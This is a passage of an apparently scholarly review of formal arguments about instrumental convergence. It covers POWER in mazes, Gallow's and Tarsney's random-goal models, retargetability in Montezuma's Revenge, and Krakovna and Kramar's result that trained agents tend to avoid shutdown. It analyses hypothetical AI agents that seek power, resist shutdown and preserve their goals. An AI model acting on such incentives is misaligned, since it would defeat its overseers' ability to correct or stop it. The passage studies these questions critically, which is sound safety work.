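With a discount factor close to 1, the highest POWER was instead in a small number of cells near the middle of the maze. Harris compares two junctions where the agent has the same number of moves. The far corner of the maze is at least ten steps from the first, while no cell is more than seven steps from the second. At γ = 0.5, this difference hardly matters because a reward seven steps away keeps less than 1% of its value, but for the far-sighted agent the second junction was clearly better. Harris found the same contrast on an irregular grid of 220 cells. He also animated the maze results as γ rose from 0.01 to 0.99, showing many local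 peaks give way to a few central ones.

A far-sighted agent will reach its best cell from anywhere in the maze. Its starting position affects only what it collects on the way, and the journey is shorter on average from central positions.

Harris notes that the maps show only relative POWER, and the animation rescales its colours in every frame. In absolute terms, a longer horizon makes positions on such a grid more alike. By the theorem on reversible moves, the POWER of neighbouring cells can differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99. On the three-by-three grid, the centre has about 0.08 more POWER than a corner when γ is near 0, and almost no more when γ is near 1, because the POWER of every cell approaches 9/10. "Concentration" here means that fewer cells stand out from the rest, while the advantage of being in one of them shrinks.

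On Harris's grids, where the agent can stay in any cell, absolute POWER rises with the planning horizon. Harris says this always happens, but in Turner and colleagues' left-hand room, where the agent can visit the second place but not stay there, POWER falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ goes from 0 to 1.

Harris suggests that if value converges on a few cells, several far-sighted agents might compete for them, though he says single-agent experiments can't settle this. The small absolute differences are a reason for caution, but they could grow once another agent can block the way, as happens in his later maze.

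### High-POWER cells and where agents go

Each value on a map of POWER is an average over thousands of goals, so the map doesn't show where an agent with a single goal will go. Once that agent knows where its best cell is, it has no reason to visit the centre unless the centre is on the way. On the three-by-three grid, a sufficiently far-sighted agent settles in the cell with the highest reward, which is the centre in only one case out of nine. Any given corner is just as likely, although corners have the least POWER.

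The central cells, like the middle of the corridor, suit an agent that doesn't yet know its goal. Harris introduces POWER by asking how you should position yourself today if you will only find out later what you want, but the agents in the simulation know their rewards from the start.

In a reply to a commenter, Harris proposed testing agents' behaviour by letting them run and plotting the POWER of each state they visit. He expected POWER to rise at first along many of the paths, as agents moved to junctions, and then to fall as they left for their particular goals. The experiment would be easy to run with his software, but he reported no results.

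Computer chess offers some evidence of how looking further ahead affects behaviour. A chess program normally searches several moves ahead and scores the positions it finds for factors such as material and safety. When programmers replaced these scores with random numbers and had the program play against itself at different search depths, the deeper searcher consistently won. Its moves tended to leave it with more legal moves later on, which is an advantage in real chess. Beal and Smith attributed this result, which chess programmers call the Beal effect, to a natural link between having many moves available and having a winning one.

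The arithmetic is similar to the hub's. The more random scores a branch contains, the higher its best score is likely to be, so a program that searches deep enough will tend to choose branches with many continuations. A program that looks only one move ahead picks a move at random. In chess, then, a longer horizon changes what the player does as well as what its positions are worth. Unlike steps in Harris's maze, which can always be reversed, chess moves can close off options for good.

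### Goals that score actions

In all these models, the agent's goal concerns the states it reaches. Turner later examined what happens to the counting argument when goals can be defined over entire histories. In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel on its first move, it "dies", meaning nothing it does afterwards affects what it observes. Turner asks how many goals favour flipping the second pixel instead.

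For an image of two pixels by two, the answer depends on what the goal can distinguish:

| What the goal scores | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Goals for which surviving is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | at least 16 in 17 |
| The whole series of images | 1 | about 3 × 10²⁹ | all but about 1 in 3 × 10²⁹ |
| The whole series of images and actions | about 3 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10²⁹ | no tendency either way |

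The goals in the last column are the rearrangements of any given goal. In the bottom row the tendency vanishes because a dead agent in this model can still choose actions, though they have no effect. If the goal scores actions as well as images, pressing the same useless buttons in a different order counts as a different history, so both first moves lead to the same number of histories. Swapping the histories in pairs then matches every goal that favours dying with one that favours surviving. Turner writes that optimal behaviour for goals of this kind will tend to look like "random twitching".

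This is the strongest formal support for the first step of the argument, that the agent chooses its actions for their outcomes. An agent that values a particular sequence of button presses for its own sake gains nothing from a master key unless picking it up is part of the sequence. Turner concludes that the convergent incentives come from caring about observations or states of the world. He mentions that one way to avoid these incentives is for agents to choose actions by how much somebody would approve of them.

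A machine whose goal mentions actions can still be harmful, and the bottom row doesn't show otherwise. Suppose the plant robot's goal gives a score of zero to any history in which it disables its own off switch, and otherwise counts the plants that are healthy at the end. The robot would leave its switch alone, but it would still go after the master key, because the rest of its goal concerns an outcome. Forbidding an action removes only one route to power, so someone would have to think of the other routes and forbid those too.

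The even split also comes from counting a huge number of goals that nobody would give a machine, such as preferring one order of useless button presses to another. Thorstad's complaint about the shutdown theorem applies here too. If the count over rearrangements is weak evidence that real agents will seek power, it is also weak evidence that they won't.

### Whether the danger lies in the plans

Some writers think the argument doesn't need any premise about what the agent is like. Rob Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, says the danger of advanced AI lies in plans, meaning sequences of actions that push the world into a hard-to-reach state. He calls it a common misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents".

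In Bensinger's thought experiment, we draw one plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, with odds that depend on each plan's length. All we know about the plan we draw is that it would succeed at something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole brain. Bensinger expects that carrying it out would, with very high probability, kill everyone. A plan that achieves something so difficult usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things, and it is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes threats. As in Bostrom's pi example, people get in the way of both, because they use food, water and sunlight and could build a rival AI with a different plan. Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe, but believes the vast majority aren't.

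Bensinger's argument never mentions a discount factor, but it implicitly assumes a long horizon by considering only plans that succeed at something very hard. This leaves out short-sighted agents, since an agent with γ = 0.9 would rarely have reason to carry out a plan that pays off only after a hundred steps.

Turner replied in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, where "psychology" covers anything that affects how a system computes its next action. He points out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, whereas Bensinger's claim is about most successful plans for a single goal. Turner calls the second claim "success-conditioned convergence" and argues that it also needs an assumption about how the system picks a plan.

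Suppose a hundred plans would achieve some goal and 99 of them are dangerous. Whether a system picks a dangerous plan depends on how it chooses. A system that picks at random will choose a dangerous plan 99% of the time. One that always picks the plan most likely to succeed will choose a dangerous plan if any of them is even slightly more reliable than the safe one. A system that checks each plan for safety and keeps looking until one passes will find the safe plan, if its check works.

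Turner calls the reliability lost by choosing a safe plan an "alignment tax". If the best plan works 90% of the time and the best safe plan 80%, the tax is ten percentage points. Its size depends on the world, but whether the system accepts the loss depends on how it chooses plans. At one extreme, no safe plan can reach the goal, so the danger lies in the task itself, whichever system attempts it. At the other, safe plans are easy to find and just as reliable as unsafe ones, so any harm comes entirely from how the system chooses.

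Turner is right that a set of plans has no effect until something chooses among them. Bensinger's thought experiment does include a way of choosing, which is a random draw weighted by length. But a rule that is only approximately right can still predict well. A commenter on Turner's essay gives the example of closing a sliding door between two containers of gas. So few arrangements of the particles put nearly all the gas on one side that nobody expects that result. In principle, a device could sort the particles by tracking each one and moving the door fast enough, but counting arrangements still explains why an ordinary person couldn't trap the gas on one side. The commenter leaves open whether AI resembles the gas. Turner replied that it is still wrong to blame the set of programs rather than the process that selects from it.

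The comparison works for gas because we know nothing is sorting the particles. AI developers, however, try to train systems to prefer some kinds of plan over others, so the argument depends on how well that training works. Bensinger expects current methods to produce systems that are more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of brilliant humans, though he says in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation.

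Several people challenged this in the discussion under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. Quintin Pope objected that training doesn't draw at random from everything that performs well. He added that we can describe any training process as a random draw with some odds, so anyone predicting disaster has to say what the odds are and how they differ from those of human learning. Another commenter doubted that lethal plans would dominate even under Bensinger's weighting by length, since the only other condition is that the plan succeeds. Richard Ngo, who co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, had a more basic objection. He said his central worry is agents that try to achieve goals, and that Bensinger was calling that worry a misconception.

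A defender of Bensinger's post replied that convergence is a property of problems rather than agents, and that newcomers often miss this. This fairly describes the third step of the argument, since the master key opens every door whoever holds it. Whether a robot takes the key depends on how it chooses between a plan that includes the key and one that doesn't.

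## What can be predicted without knowing an agent's goals

Two philosophers have asked how much we could predict about such a choice if we knew nothing about the robot's goal. Both use decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, instead of a Markov decision process. In their models, the agent's goal assigns one score to each complete outcome, rather than a reward at every step, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected score. Neither model has a discount factor, so delay counts against a plan only if the goal penalises it.

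### Drawing desires at random

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. Sia's desires assign a number to every possible world, meaning a complete history of everything that happens. These include worlds in which Sia dies early, so Sia could want to die.

Gallow represents our ignorance of these desires by drawing the scores at random under three conditions. Every world has the same average score. A score is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as the same distance below it. Learning one world's score gives no information about any other world's.

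For any two plans, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first, whether the plans involve building a fortress or self-destructing. This is because reversing Sia's desires, so that a world that scored 3 above average now scores 3 below, also reverses Sia's preference between the plans, and the reversed desires are just as likely as the original ones.

This also limits predictions about whole plans. A plan is the best only if it beats every other plan, and it beats any particular one only half the time, so no plan has more than a 50% chance of being the best.

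For most of the results, Gallow also assumes that two different acts never lead to the same world. A complete history includes what Sia did, and Sia might care about that. For example, if Sia loves calculating the digits of pi, it might not want to stop in order to seize more computers.

### Three biases

In online replies to readers, Gallow explained that Sia has a "bias" towards an option if the chance of choosing it is above 1/N, where N is the number of options. Sia can therefore be biased towards an option and still be unlikely to choose it. Similarly, someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to pick either.

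Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, provided all the scores come from the same normal distribution (a bell curve). An act that leads to one world for certain is worth that world's score, which may be far above or below average. An act that could lead to many worlds is worth an average of their scores, so high and low scores partly cancel out. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, while two others each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The certain act is the best of the three for about 40% of possible desires and the worst for about another 40%. Each of the other two is the best for about 30%.

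No option can be ruled out, because with n options, each has at least a 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best. That is 25% for three options and 12.5% for four.

Sia also has a bias towards choices that lead to more choices. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's prize. Suppose there are ten prizes and Sia must take the last one if it gets that far. Only one of the ten plans is to take the first prize. If the scores of the ten outcomes are drawn in the same way, Sia waits on the first day for 90% of possible desires. This is the same arithmetic as for the robot with 99 rooms and an off switch. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that commit to a whole plan at the start and in agents that decide again at each stage.

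The remaining bias is towards keeping the same desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b. It can keep its present desires and choose by them, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Sia may care whether its desires have changed, so it compares three outcomes: a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones. If the outcomes' scores are again drawn in the same way, each outcome is best for a third of possible desires. Keeping the old desires leaves two of the three outcomes available, so Sia keeps them in two thirds of cases. As with the prizes, the advantage comes from having more outcomes to choose from.

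Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes it, arguing that abandoning a goal doesn't mean failing to take the means to a goal the agent still has. This is an objection to calling the change irrational, but it doesn't affect the calculation, because Sia compares the three outcomes while it still has its old desires.

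### Why Gallow leaves power off the list

A bias towards more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one in six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Most plans begin with roulette, so Gallow concludes that Sia is more likely to play than to take the safe option. With normally distributed scores and a limit of two rounds, about 64% of possible desires favour playing at least once. The figure seems absurd because random desires don't treat death as bad, so a world in which Sia dies in the first round is as likely to get a high score as any other.

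Gallow describes two opposing biases that affect plans that begin by gathering power. There may be more of these plans, because gathering power early can open up more choices later. But their results are also harder to predict, which makes each one less likely to be the best. When a reader proposed a model with technology and resources, Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue, because seeking power takes time and may fail. Some people have replied that a superintelligent agent would lose little by seeking power. Gallow answers that what counts as a loss depends on what the agent wants, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. His answer is good for time and effort but less convincing for the risk of failure, which should fall as an agent becomes more capable,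 whatever it wants.

### Whole plans and first moves

One reader of *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft Gallow posted in 2023, objected that even odds between whole plans don't determine what Sia will do first. Nearly all the best plans might begin by improving technology, even though any two plans are equally likely to be the better one.

A robot on a long straight track illustrates the objection. On its first turn it can step left, step right or build an engine, and on its second it can step left or right. A step covers one metre without the engine and ten metres with it. That makes six plans, two for each first move. Suppose the robot wants to end up as far as possible in one direction, and is equally likely to prefer left or right. If two plans end in different places, the robot is equally likely to prefer either one, as Gallow's result implies. But it builds the engine whichever direction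 it prefers, because it can then travel ten metres that way instead of at most two.

Gallow assumes that an agent's scores for different worlds are independent. That excludes this goal, because a robot that likes being two metres to the right also likes being ten metres to the right. If the scores for the six plans were independent, building the engine would be the best first step only one time in three, the same as stepping left or stepping right. Another reader criticised the independence assumption, saying we should expect an agent to value similar worlds similarly.

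Gallow chose what seemed the most natural distribution and reasonably invited critics to propose a better one. But most goals we can describe treat similar worlds alike, so the lack of a bias towards technology or resources in Gallow's results may come more from the independence assumption than from instrumental reasoning itself.

### Tarsney's random agents

Tarsney assumes less about the distribution of goals. In Tarsney's model, a decision tree branches wherever the agent makes a choice or chance intervenes, and every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and Tarsney calls a utility function "randomly generated" if it comes from a distribution with three properties:

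- It is *symmetric*, which means that rearranging the utilities among the outcomes doesn't affect how likely they are.
- It is *regular*, which means that it gives some probability to every region of possible utility functions, however small.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*, which means that the probability of valuing every outcome equally is zero. An agent with such a function would in effect have no goals.

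Unlike Gallow, Tarsney doesn't require the scores to be independent or to balance around an average. But Tarsney's symmetry condition still excludes the robot on the track. Under that condition all outcomes are interchangeable, so neighbouring places can't be more alike in value than distant ones.

Each branch of the tree gives the agent access to a set of *lotteries*, meaning ways of spreading probability over the outcomes. A ranking of branches counts as a convergent instrumental goal if random agents tend to choose the higher-ranked of two branches. Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence:

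- *Weak*: a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked branch as the lower-ranked one.
- *Strict*: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked branch.
- *Absolute*: it chooses the higher-ranked branch with probability 1.

Each claim has to hold for every distribution with the three properties. An agent that finds two branches equally good picks one at random.

### What it means to have more power

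Under Tarsney's simplest definition, *inclusion*, one branch has more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Suppose one branch leads only to the library, while another lets a robot choose between the library and the workshop. A robot that prefers the workshop takes the larger branch, while one that prefers the library can get there either way and picks each branch with equal probability. If no robot values the two places equally, robots choose the larger branch three times out of four.

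Tarsney proves that inclusion is strictly convergent. It isn't absolutely convergent, because the coin sometimes lands the other way. The robot that prefers the library also wouldn't give up anything to get the larger branch.

*Interiority* is more demanding because the stronger branch has to extend the weaker one's set of lotteries in every direction. For example, suppose the weaker branch gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. The stronger branch lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2, with 1/4 left for each of the others. Any agent with a preference among the three does better with the stronger branch, because it can make the outcome it likes best more likely. Interiority is therefore absolutely convergent. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power may provide this kind of advantage, though only approximately.

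Few real choices fit either definition, because most options close off something that another option leaves open. *Permuted inclusion* covers more cases by ignoring which outcomes an agent can bring about. It lets us swap the names of outcomes before comparing two branches, much as Turner and colleagues do with states. But Tarsney proves that permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent.

In the counterexample, an agent can go up or down. Going up leads to a lottery over outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the names of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the "up" lottery into the first of these. Since going down also offers a second lottery, it gives the agent more power by this definition.

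Call the utilities of the three outcomes u₁, u₂ and u₃, and subtract the expected utility of each "down" lottery from that of the "up" lottery:

up − (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) = (1/2 − 1/3)u₁ + (1/3 − 1/2)u₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/6

up − (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) = (1/2 − 1/6)u₁ + (1/3 − 2/3)u₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/3

Both differences are positive if u₁ > u₂ and negative if u₁ < u₂. So the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and these two cases are equally likely by symmetry. The extra lottery gives outcome 2 an even higher probability, which only matters to agents that would have gone down anyway.

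Tarsney restores strict convergence by combining the two ideas in a condition called *permuted interiority*. After the swap, the weaker branch's lotteries must fit inside the stronger branch's set with room on every side. The counterexample fails this condition because both branches always give outcome 3 a probability of 1/6.

### Whether the results are true by definition

Gallow warns that some definitions make it trivial that power is useful, such as defining it as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without any downside. Free birthday candles are useful in the same sense, but nobody concludes that superintelligent machines will carry them.

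Tarsney quotes this objection and accepts that the results on inclusion and interiority are elementary, but argues that they cover several familiar instrumental goals. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had died. Survival therefore offers at least the lotteries that death does. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can always ignore it.

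Tarsney also argues that the results have implications for how much risk an agent would take to get power. In the example with three outcomes, suppose the agent can either take the weaker branch or try for the stronger one, with a probability p of getting its worst outcome instead. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 1/3 from the weaker branch and 1/2 from the stronger. It should try if (1−p)/2 is more than 1/3, that is, if p is below 1/3. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 2/3 from the weaker branch and 3/4 from the stronger, so it should try only if p is below 1/9. If utilities are rescaled so that the best outcome is worth 1 and the worst 0, the limit on p for every other goal lies between these two. So every agent with a preference among the three outcomes would accept a one in ten chance of its worst outcome to get the stronger branch.

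That does not follow from a definition alone. Permuted inclusion also counts against the charge of triviality, because it is a reasonable definition of power that turned out not to be strictly convergent.

The objection is stronger against the application to survival. Surviving includes everything that death offers only if the agent doesn't care whether it died or stood idle. Gallow assumes that different acts never lead to the same world, so the branches share no outcomes and can't be compared by inclusion or interiority. Much of the disagreement about survival is therefore about whether an agent's goal can depend on how an outcome came about.

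Tarsney discusses a related case, in which an agent dislikes the act of seeking power. If this dislike can be strong enough, no goal is absolutely convergent. But if we know nothing about the agent, it may be just as likely to enjoy seeking power, so Tarsney thinks weak and strict convergence could still hold. This defence fails once we know something about how the agent acquired its goals.

### Why no ranking covers every choice

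Tarsney proves that no ranking of power can compare every pair of branches and still be convergent, even weakly. Suppose there are four outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one of them, and gives each of the other three a probability of 1/3. The other branch lets it raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. The better branch depends on how easily the agent is satisfied:

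| Utilities of the four outcomes | Expected utility if it rules one out | Expected utility if it raises one |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 (easy to please) | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 (hard to please) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney's three conditions allow distributions in which nearly all agents are easy to please and distributions in which nearly all are hard to please. A ranking that puts either branch first will therefore be wrong about one of these groups.

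Turner and colleagues' POWER ranks every state, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of rewards. Tarsney's result shows that without that choice, we can't always predict even which of two branches an agent is more likely to take.

### Agents close to absolute power

The problem becomes less serious when an agent could gain almost complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position offers higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. Absolute power may be impossible in practice, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so an agent should value nearly absolute power almost as highly.

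Suppose a third branch in the four-outcome example would let the agent give its favourite outcome a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. The hard-to-please agent would expect 0.97 from this branch, compared with 0.5 from its best alternative, so it would accept a risk of up to about 48% of getting one of its worst outcomes instead. The easy-to-please agent would expect 0.99, slightly less than the 1 it gets by ruling out the bad outcome, so it has no reason to seek control. Tarsney allows for such exceptions, saying that near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it would mean giving up a great deal.

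How much the theory predicts therefore depends on what an agent could realistically achieve. If some future AI systems have a good chance of gaining nearly total control, Tarsney thinks most goals would give them a reason to try. In a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. Seeking more power is also risky and rules out options such as a quiet private life. If future AI systems face similar conditions, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to tell us relatively little about what they will do.

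Even agents that want power may not want it enough to do great harm. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare them to nation-states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors, because they may also care somewhat about the welfare of people in other countries.

Thorstad reads Gallow's work as evidence that we can't show agents will seek power in any troubling sense without assuming more about what they are like and what they want. Tarsney's two groups support this reading, since we can't tell from the decision tree whether an agent will be easy or hard to please. That depends on how the agent acquired its goals, and Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even close to random.

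## From randomly drawn goals to trained agents

Designers usually train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards for some of them and adjusts itself to take the rewarded ones more often. The designers choose the rewards instead of drawing a goal at random, and they start again if they don't like the results. We can therefore learn about the finished agent from a count of possible goals only if something connects the count to this process.

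Two papers try to connect the results about randomly drawn goals to trained agents. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the requirement that agents behave optimally and applies the counting argument to the settings of a training process. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) still counts goals, but only those that fit what the agent did in training.

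### Retargetable decision procedures

Turner and Tadepalli describe a decision procedure as a function that takes a *parameter* and returns a probability for each outcome. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else a designer might vary. Their version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: the player runs into a ghost and dies, survives and ends up with a cherry, or survives and ends up with an apple.

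A procedure is *retargetable* from death to fruit if some rearrangement of the parameter turns every setting that makes death more likely than fruit into one that makes fruit more likely than death.

One of their examples has no goal. The parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6, and Pac-Man dies if it is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers turns the fatal setting into a different safe one, so safe settings outnumber fatal ones by five to one.

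The general theorem works the same way. Suppose n rearrangements each turn every setting that favours death into one that favours fruit, and no two of them produce the same setting. Then within every orbit (a set of settings that are all rearrangements of one another), the settings that favour fruit outnumber those that favour death by at least n to one.

The agent therefore doesn't have to be good at getting what it wants. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which can be assigned in six ways. A perfect agent picks the best outcome, a sloppy agent picks each outcome with a probability proportional to its utility, and a perverse agent always picks the worst.

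| Utility of death | Arrangements | Perfect player | Sloppy player | Perverse player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | dies | dies 2 times in 3 | survives |
| 5 | 2 | survives | dies 1 time in 3 | survives |
| 0 | 2 | survives | survives | dies |

Each player favours survival in four of the six arrangements. The perfect and perverse players disagree about when to die, but for both, only one of the three outcomes involves dying. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes is retargetable. A player that picks an outcome at random also meets the definition, because it never favours death, which leaves nothing to reverse. A player that always runs into the ghost doesn't meet it, because no setting changes what it does.

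### Montezuma's Revenge

Their largest example is the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. They worked out on paper how different kinds of agent should behave in the game, without training any.

The player can start by moving up, down, left or right, or by jumping. Suppose the parameter gives each of these actions a reward and the player takes the action with the highest reward. Then for every parameter setting that leads the player to move down, at least four lead it to take another action. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same for a player that has to learn the rewards by trying the actions.

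Suppose that every action except "down" kills the player. By the same count, most parameter settings lead to an early death. But if the parameter assigns rewards to the places where the player could end up, most settings favour staying alive, which means going down. We can't predict survival from retargetability without knowing whether the parameter scores actions or outcomes, as Turner found in the webcam example. Turner and Tadepalli think that retargetability over actions is less worrying, but less useful to designers.

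To study longer-term behaviour, they consider the screen after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the score, the player's possessions and the surroundings can all vary. If there were 50 possible screens inside the room and 5,000 outside, a planner that always reached the screen with the highest reward would leave the room under at least 100 times as many settings as it would stay.

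A learning algorithm can't check every plan of 1,000 steps, so it can only aim for outcomes it has found by exploring. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to get out of the first room. No change to the reward function will send it to the other rooms, so it isn't retargetable towards them.

Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, and the agent's reward is the total value of the items it holds at the end. Each kind of item has a different positive value. The agent can get only a key in the first room, but it can also get a sword in the others. If the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, so swapping their values would make the agent leave to get the sword. An optimal agent would leave in either case, because a key and a sword are worth more than a key alone, but the argument also applies to less thorough agents.

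Turner and Tadepalli expect better training algorithms to be more retargetable, since a good algorithm can teach many different tasks. They speculate that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals. If so, they write, advanced reinforcement learning would produce agents that tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function.

The forecast depends most on the assumption that rearranging the rewards in training will redirect the trained agent from one outcome to another. That assumption is plausible for a good algorithm, but the result, like the earlier theorems, doesn't show whether the reward function designers actually choose will lead to power-seeking.

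### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar consider an agent that has already been trained with a reward function chosen by its designers. They assume that the agent learns a goal, also represented as a reward function, which may differ from the one used in training. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's action in each state it visited during training was the best one available.

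Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour is equally consistent with a goal of reaching the coin and a goal of reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

For the question of shutdown, suppose that the plant robot has finished its training in one building and now stands in the lobby of another. One action shuts it down for good, and the others lead to the rest of the building. Krakovna and Kramar make these assumptions:

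- The robot didn't visit the lobby or the shutdown state in training, and from the lobby it can't get back to any state that it did visit.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The robot is far-sighted.
- Training picks the robot's goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set.

The robot collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect a room's reward repeatedly by staying there or coming back. Let V be the expected discounted number of visits to a room, with a visit at the next step counted as 1. If the room is k steps away and the robot can stay there, V is γᵏ⁻¹/(1−γ). V is then greater than 1 for rooms up to 22 steps away at γ = 0.9, and up to 459 steps away at γ = 0.99.

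Suppose shutdown has reward x and the room has reward r, so that using the room is worth rV. If shutdown is better than any alternative for some goal, then x must be greater than rV, and since V is greater than 1, x must also be greater than r. Swapping the two rewards makes using the room worth xV and shutdown worth only r, so the robot should no longer shut down.

The swap changes rewards only in states that the robot never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal stays in the training-compatible set. If n rooms have V greater than 1, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that don't. At least n/(n+1) of the compatible goals therefore favour staying on. If the goal is drawn uniformly from the set, the robot avoids shutdown with at least that probability. The hub example gave the same figure for γ near 1. A higher discount factor can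 raise the figure because more distant rooms then count.

The conclusion that swapped goals stay in the set also assumes that the robot couldn't reach the new building during training. If it could have, staying in the old building would have been a mistake under a goal that placed enormous value on one of the new building's rooms, so the robot's behaviour in training would rule that goal out.

Without the assumption about negative rewards, the result can reverse. Suppose shutdown and three rooms, each one step away, have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. At γ = 0.9, staying in a room is worth ten times its reward, while shutdown gives its reward only once. Even when shutdown has the 4, the robot does better in the room with the 3, so no arrangement favours shutdown. If we subtract 5 from every reward, staying in a room is worth at most −10 and shutdown is worth at least −4, so every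 arrangement favours shutdown. The theorem therefore doesn't cover tasks that penalise every step, where the robot does best by finishing quickly.

But the result depends mostly on the uniform draw. Because the robot can't return to any familiar state, nothing in its training affects the comparison between shutdown and the rooms. An untrained robot whose rewards for the new building were drawn at random would have the same minimum probability of avoiding shutdown. The theorem extends the earlier counts to trained agents by assuming that training doesn't influence the choice in question.

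CoinRun is evidence against this assumption. Suppose a new level has 100 places where the agent could settle. Under the formal definition, compatible goals can give any of these places the highest reward, so a far-sighted agent with a uniformly drawn goal should settle at the end of the level only about one time in 100. The real agent ran to the end because it had earned its rewards there.

Turner raised the same objection in a 2023 online exchange with Krakovna. He cited a simulated mouse that had learned to find cheese near one corner of a maze and still tended to head for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't predict where such an agent will go, but argued that it can still predict a tendency to seek power. That may be right, because an agent can't reach a corner or the end of a level once it has been shut off. But this reason for staying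 on comes from the goal the agent learned and doesn't depend on counting the alternatives.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad doubts that we can learn anything about how an agent will behave from permuted goals. In the example with two rooms, suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each of the two places in the left-hand room at 2, each of the two places in the right-hand room at 1, and everything else at 0. It should shut down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of a place on the right, a far-sighted agent should go right, and if we swap it with that of a place on the left, the agent should go left. Thorstad calls facts about what the agent would do with other values "motivationally inert", because the agent acts on the values it has.

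The count could still matter if the agent had nearly had one of the other sets of values. A slightly different design or training environment might then have made it avoid shutdown, and if we trained many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid it. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues' model can't support this claim because it doesn't include training. He also finds the claim implausible for an agent that is reasonably good at learning values.

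To illustrate this, Thorstad extends the example of the old lady crossing the street by adding blackmail, valued at −150, and murder, valued at −500. Half of all rearrangements of the values favour a crime when the only options are help and robbery, and three quarters do when all four are available. But the longer list of crimes doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up to commit one.

Turner and Tadepalli could reply that their theorem isn't about an agent's motives. In their account, rearranging a parameter gives the same training process a different instruction, and a process that couldn't follow different instructions would be of little use. That is a fair answer to the charge of inertness, but Thorstad also objects that their speculation about trained agents goes well beyond what they have proved and needs its own argument.

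Krakovna and Kramar have a stronger reply, because their model excludes goals that conflict with the agent's behaviour in training. If Thorstad had many chances to rob people while growing up and never took them, that record would rule out a goal that ranks robbery above helping. It would leave open only what he would do in situations he has never faced. But people don't choose at random in new situations either. Someone who has never had the chance to blackmail anyone will probably refuse when it comes, for much the same reasons that they don't steal. The theorem doesn't account for this carry-over from familiar situations to new ones, which designers hope training will produce.

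### Turner's later reservations

Turner had begun to doubt the link between rewards and goals by the time the retargetability paper came out. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli admit to using "reward function" somewhat loosely, as if it described a trained agent's goals. Rewards change a neural network during training, but they don't guarantee that it will try to maximise reward in new situations.

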